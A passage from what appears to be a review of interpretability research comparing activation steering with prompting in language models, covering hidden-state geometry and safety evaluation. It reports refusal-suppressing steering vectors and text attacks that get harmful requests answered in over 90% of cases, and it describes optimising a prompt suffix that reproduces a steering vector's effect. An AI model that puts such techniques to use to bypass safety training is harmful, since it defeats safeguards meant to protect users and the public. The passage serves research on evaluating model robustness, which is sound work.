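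They conclude that examples and steering produce a similar result in different ways. The distances alone can't establish this, because a shift in roughly the right direction still increases the distance to the steered state if it is too long. For example, if the steering shift has length 1 and the examples' shift has length 3, with a cosine of 0.5 between them, the examples move the state 1.5 units in the steering direction, further than steering itself does, yet the distance grows from 1 to 2.65. A prompt with 64 examples changes much besides refusal, so its shift is probably long. Projections onto the refusal direction would show whether the examples also move the state the way steering does, as Arditi and colleagues found for other prompts that suppress refusal.

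In a further test, Mishra and colleagues showed Llama a steered reply and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, but its hidden states still didn't match the steered ones. Copying is a special case, because the prompt already contains the answer, but the result shows that a prompted model can produce the same words as a steered one from different hidden states. This contradicts their claim, in a caption, that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt".

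### When an unreachable state matters

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish two ways an intervention can produce unnatural states. They call the unnatural part of a state harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, because it then has no effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath used the same idea to explain how different steering vectors can have equal effects. In the second case, the unnatural state activates pathways that ordinary inputs never use. The model may then produce the expected output through an unusual computation, or behave differently on inputs the researcher didn't test.

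Grant and colleagues demonstrate the harmful kind only in constructed examples. They found that three common interventions, including one based on mean differences, moved real models' states away from their natural distribution. They note that this shift alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

Other work suggests that, in practice, steered states can differ from those that prompts produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares adding a fixed vector with moving along a curved surface fitted to a model's natural states. Adding the vector led to outputs far from those the model normally produces, while moving along the surface kept them close. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the loss of ability under strong steering by assuming that larger vectors push states further from such a surface. That would fit the incoherent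 replies that strong steering often causes, but the paper assumes it rather than measuring it.

The gap between steered and prompted states isn't inevitable, though. Through most of the network, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer steering produced states closer to a prompt's than a reworded version of that prompt did. A practical gap is therefore most plausible when steering is strong, constant and applied at one layer. Mishra and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how close prompts can come to steered states.

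### What steering says about prompts

Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations report a model's weakness to steering separately from its weakness to prompts. Researchers often show that a steering vector makes a model answer harmful requests and take this as a sign that its safety training is fragile. But steering requires access to the model's internals, and most users can only send text.

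The best support for this comes from a comparison of seven models, not from the theorem. In the ordinary Llama-3-8B, a simple text-only attack avoided a refusal for 93% of harmful requests, and steering for 99%. In a version trained to withstand harmful changes to its hidden states, the text attack never worked, but steering still worked for 91%. Steering worked at least 91% of the time in all seven models, so the steering results don't reveal which one resisted the text attack. A different prompt might have worked on that model. The test also counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply was useless.

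Mishra and colleagues also apply the theorem to a theory by Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in which steering and worked examples both change a model's belief about which concept is relevant. They argue that steering and examples can't be equivalent if steering produces states that no examples produce. This argument rules out identical hidden states, but the theory could still predict behaviour correctly if different states produce the same belief.

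The strongest reply to the warning is to find text that has the same effect as the vector. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, added a steering vector at the template tokens between a request and its answer and recorded the resulting states at four layers. He then searched for a suffix to the request that would bring the unsteered states of those tokens as close as possible to the recorded ones. The suffix for a vector that makes a model answer in German reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and it also worked for other requests and in other models. The match was weaker for a vector that suppresses refusal.

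Searching for the suffix requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can use the finished suffix through an ordinary chat window. A successful steering vector can therefore lead to a prompt with much the same effect, even if no prompt reaches the steered state exactly. Akar concludes that text can reproduce the behaviour a vector produces, with some remaining error that depends on the concept.

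German is an easy case, since a plain request to answer in German would also work. The search fitted the suffix to the states of only one model, so the suffix's success in other models suggests that it acts partly through its meaning. The most informative test would compare how close the fitted suffix and the plain request each bring the model's hidden states to the steered states. If the suffix brings them much closer, the search has found more than another way of asking for German.
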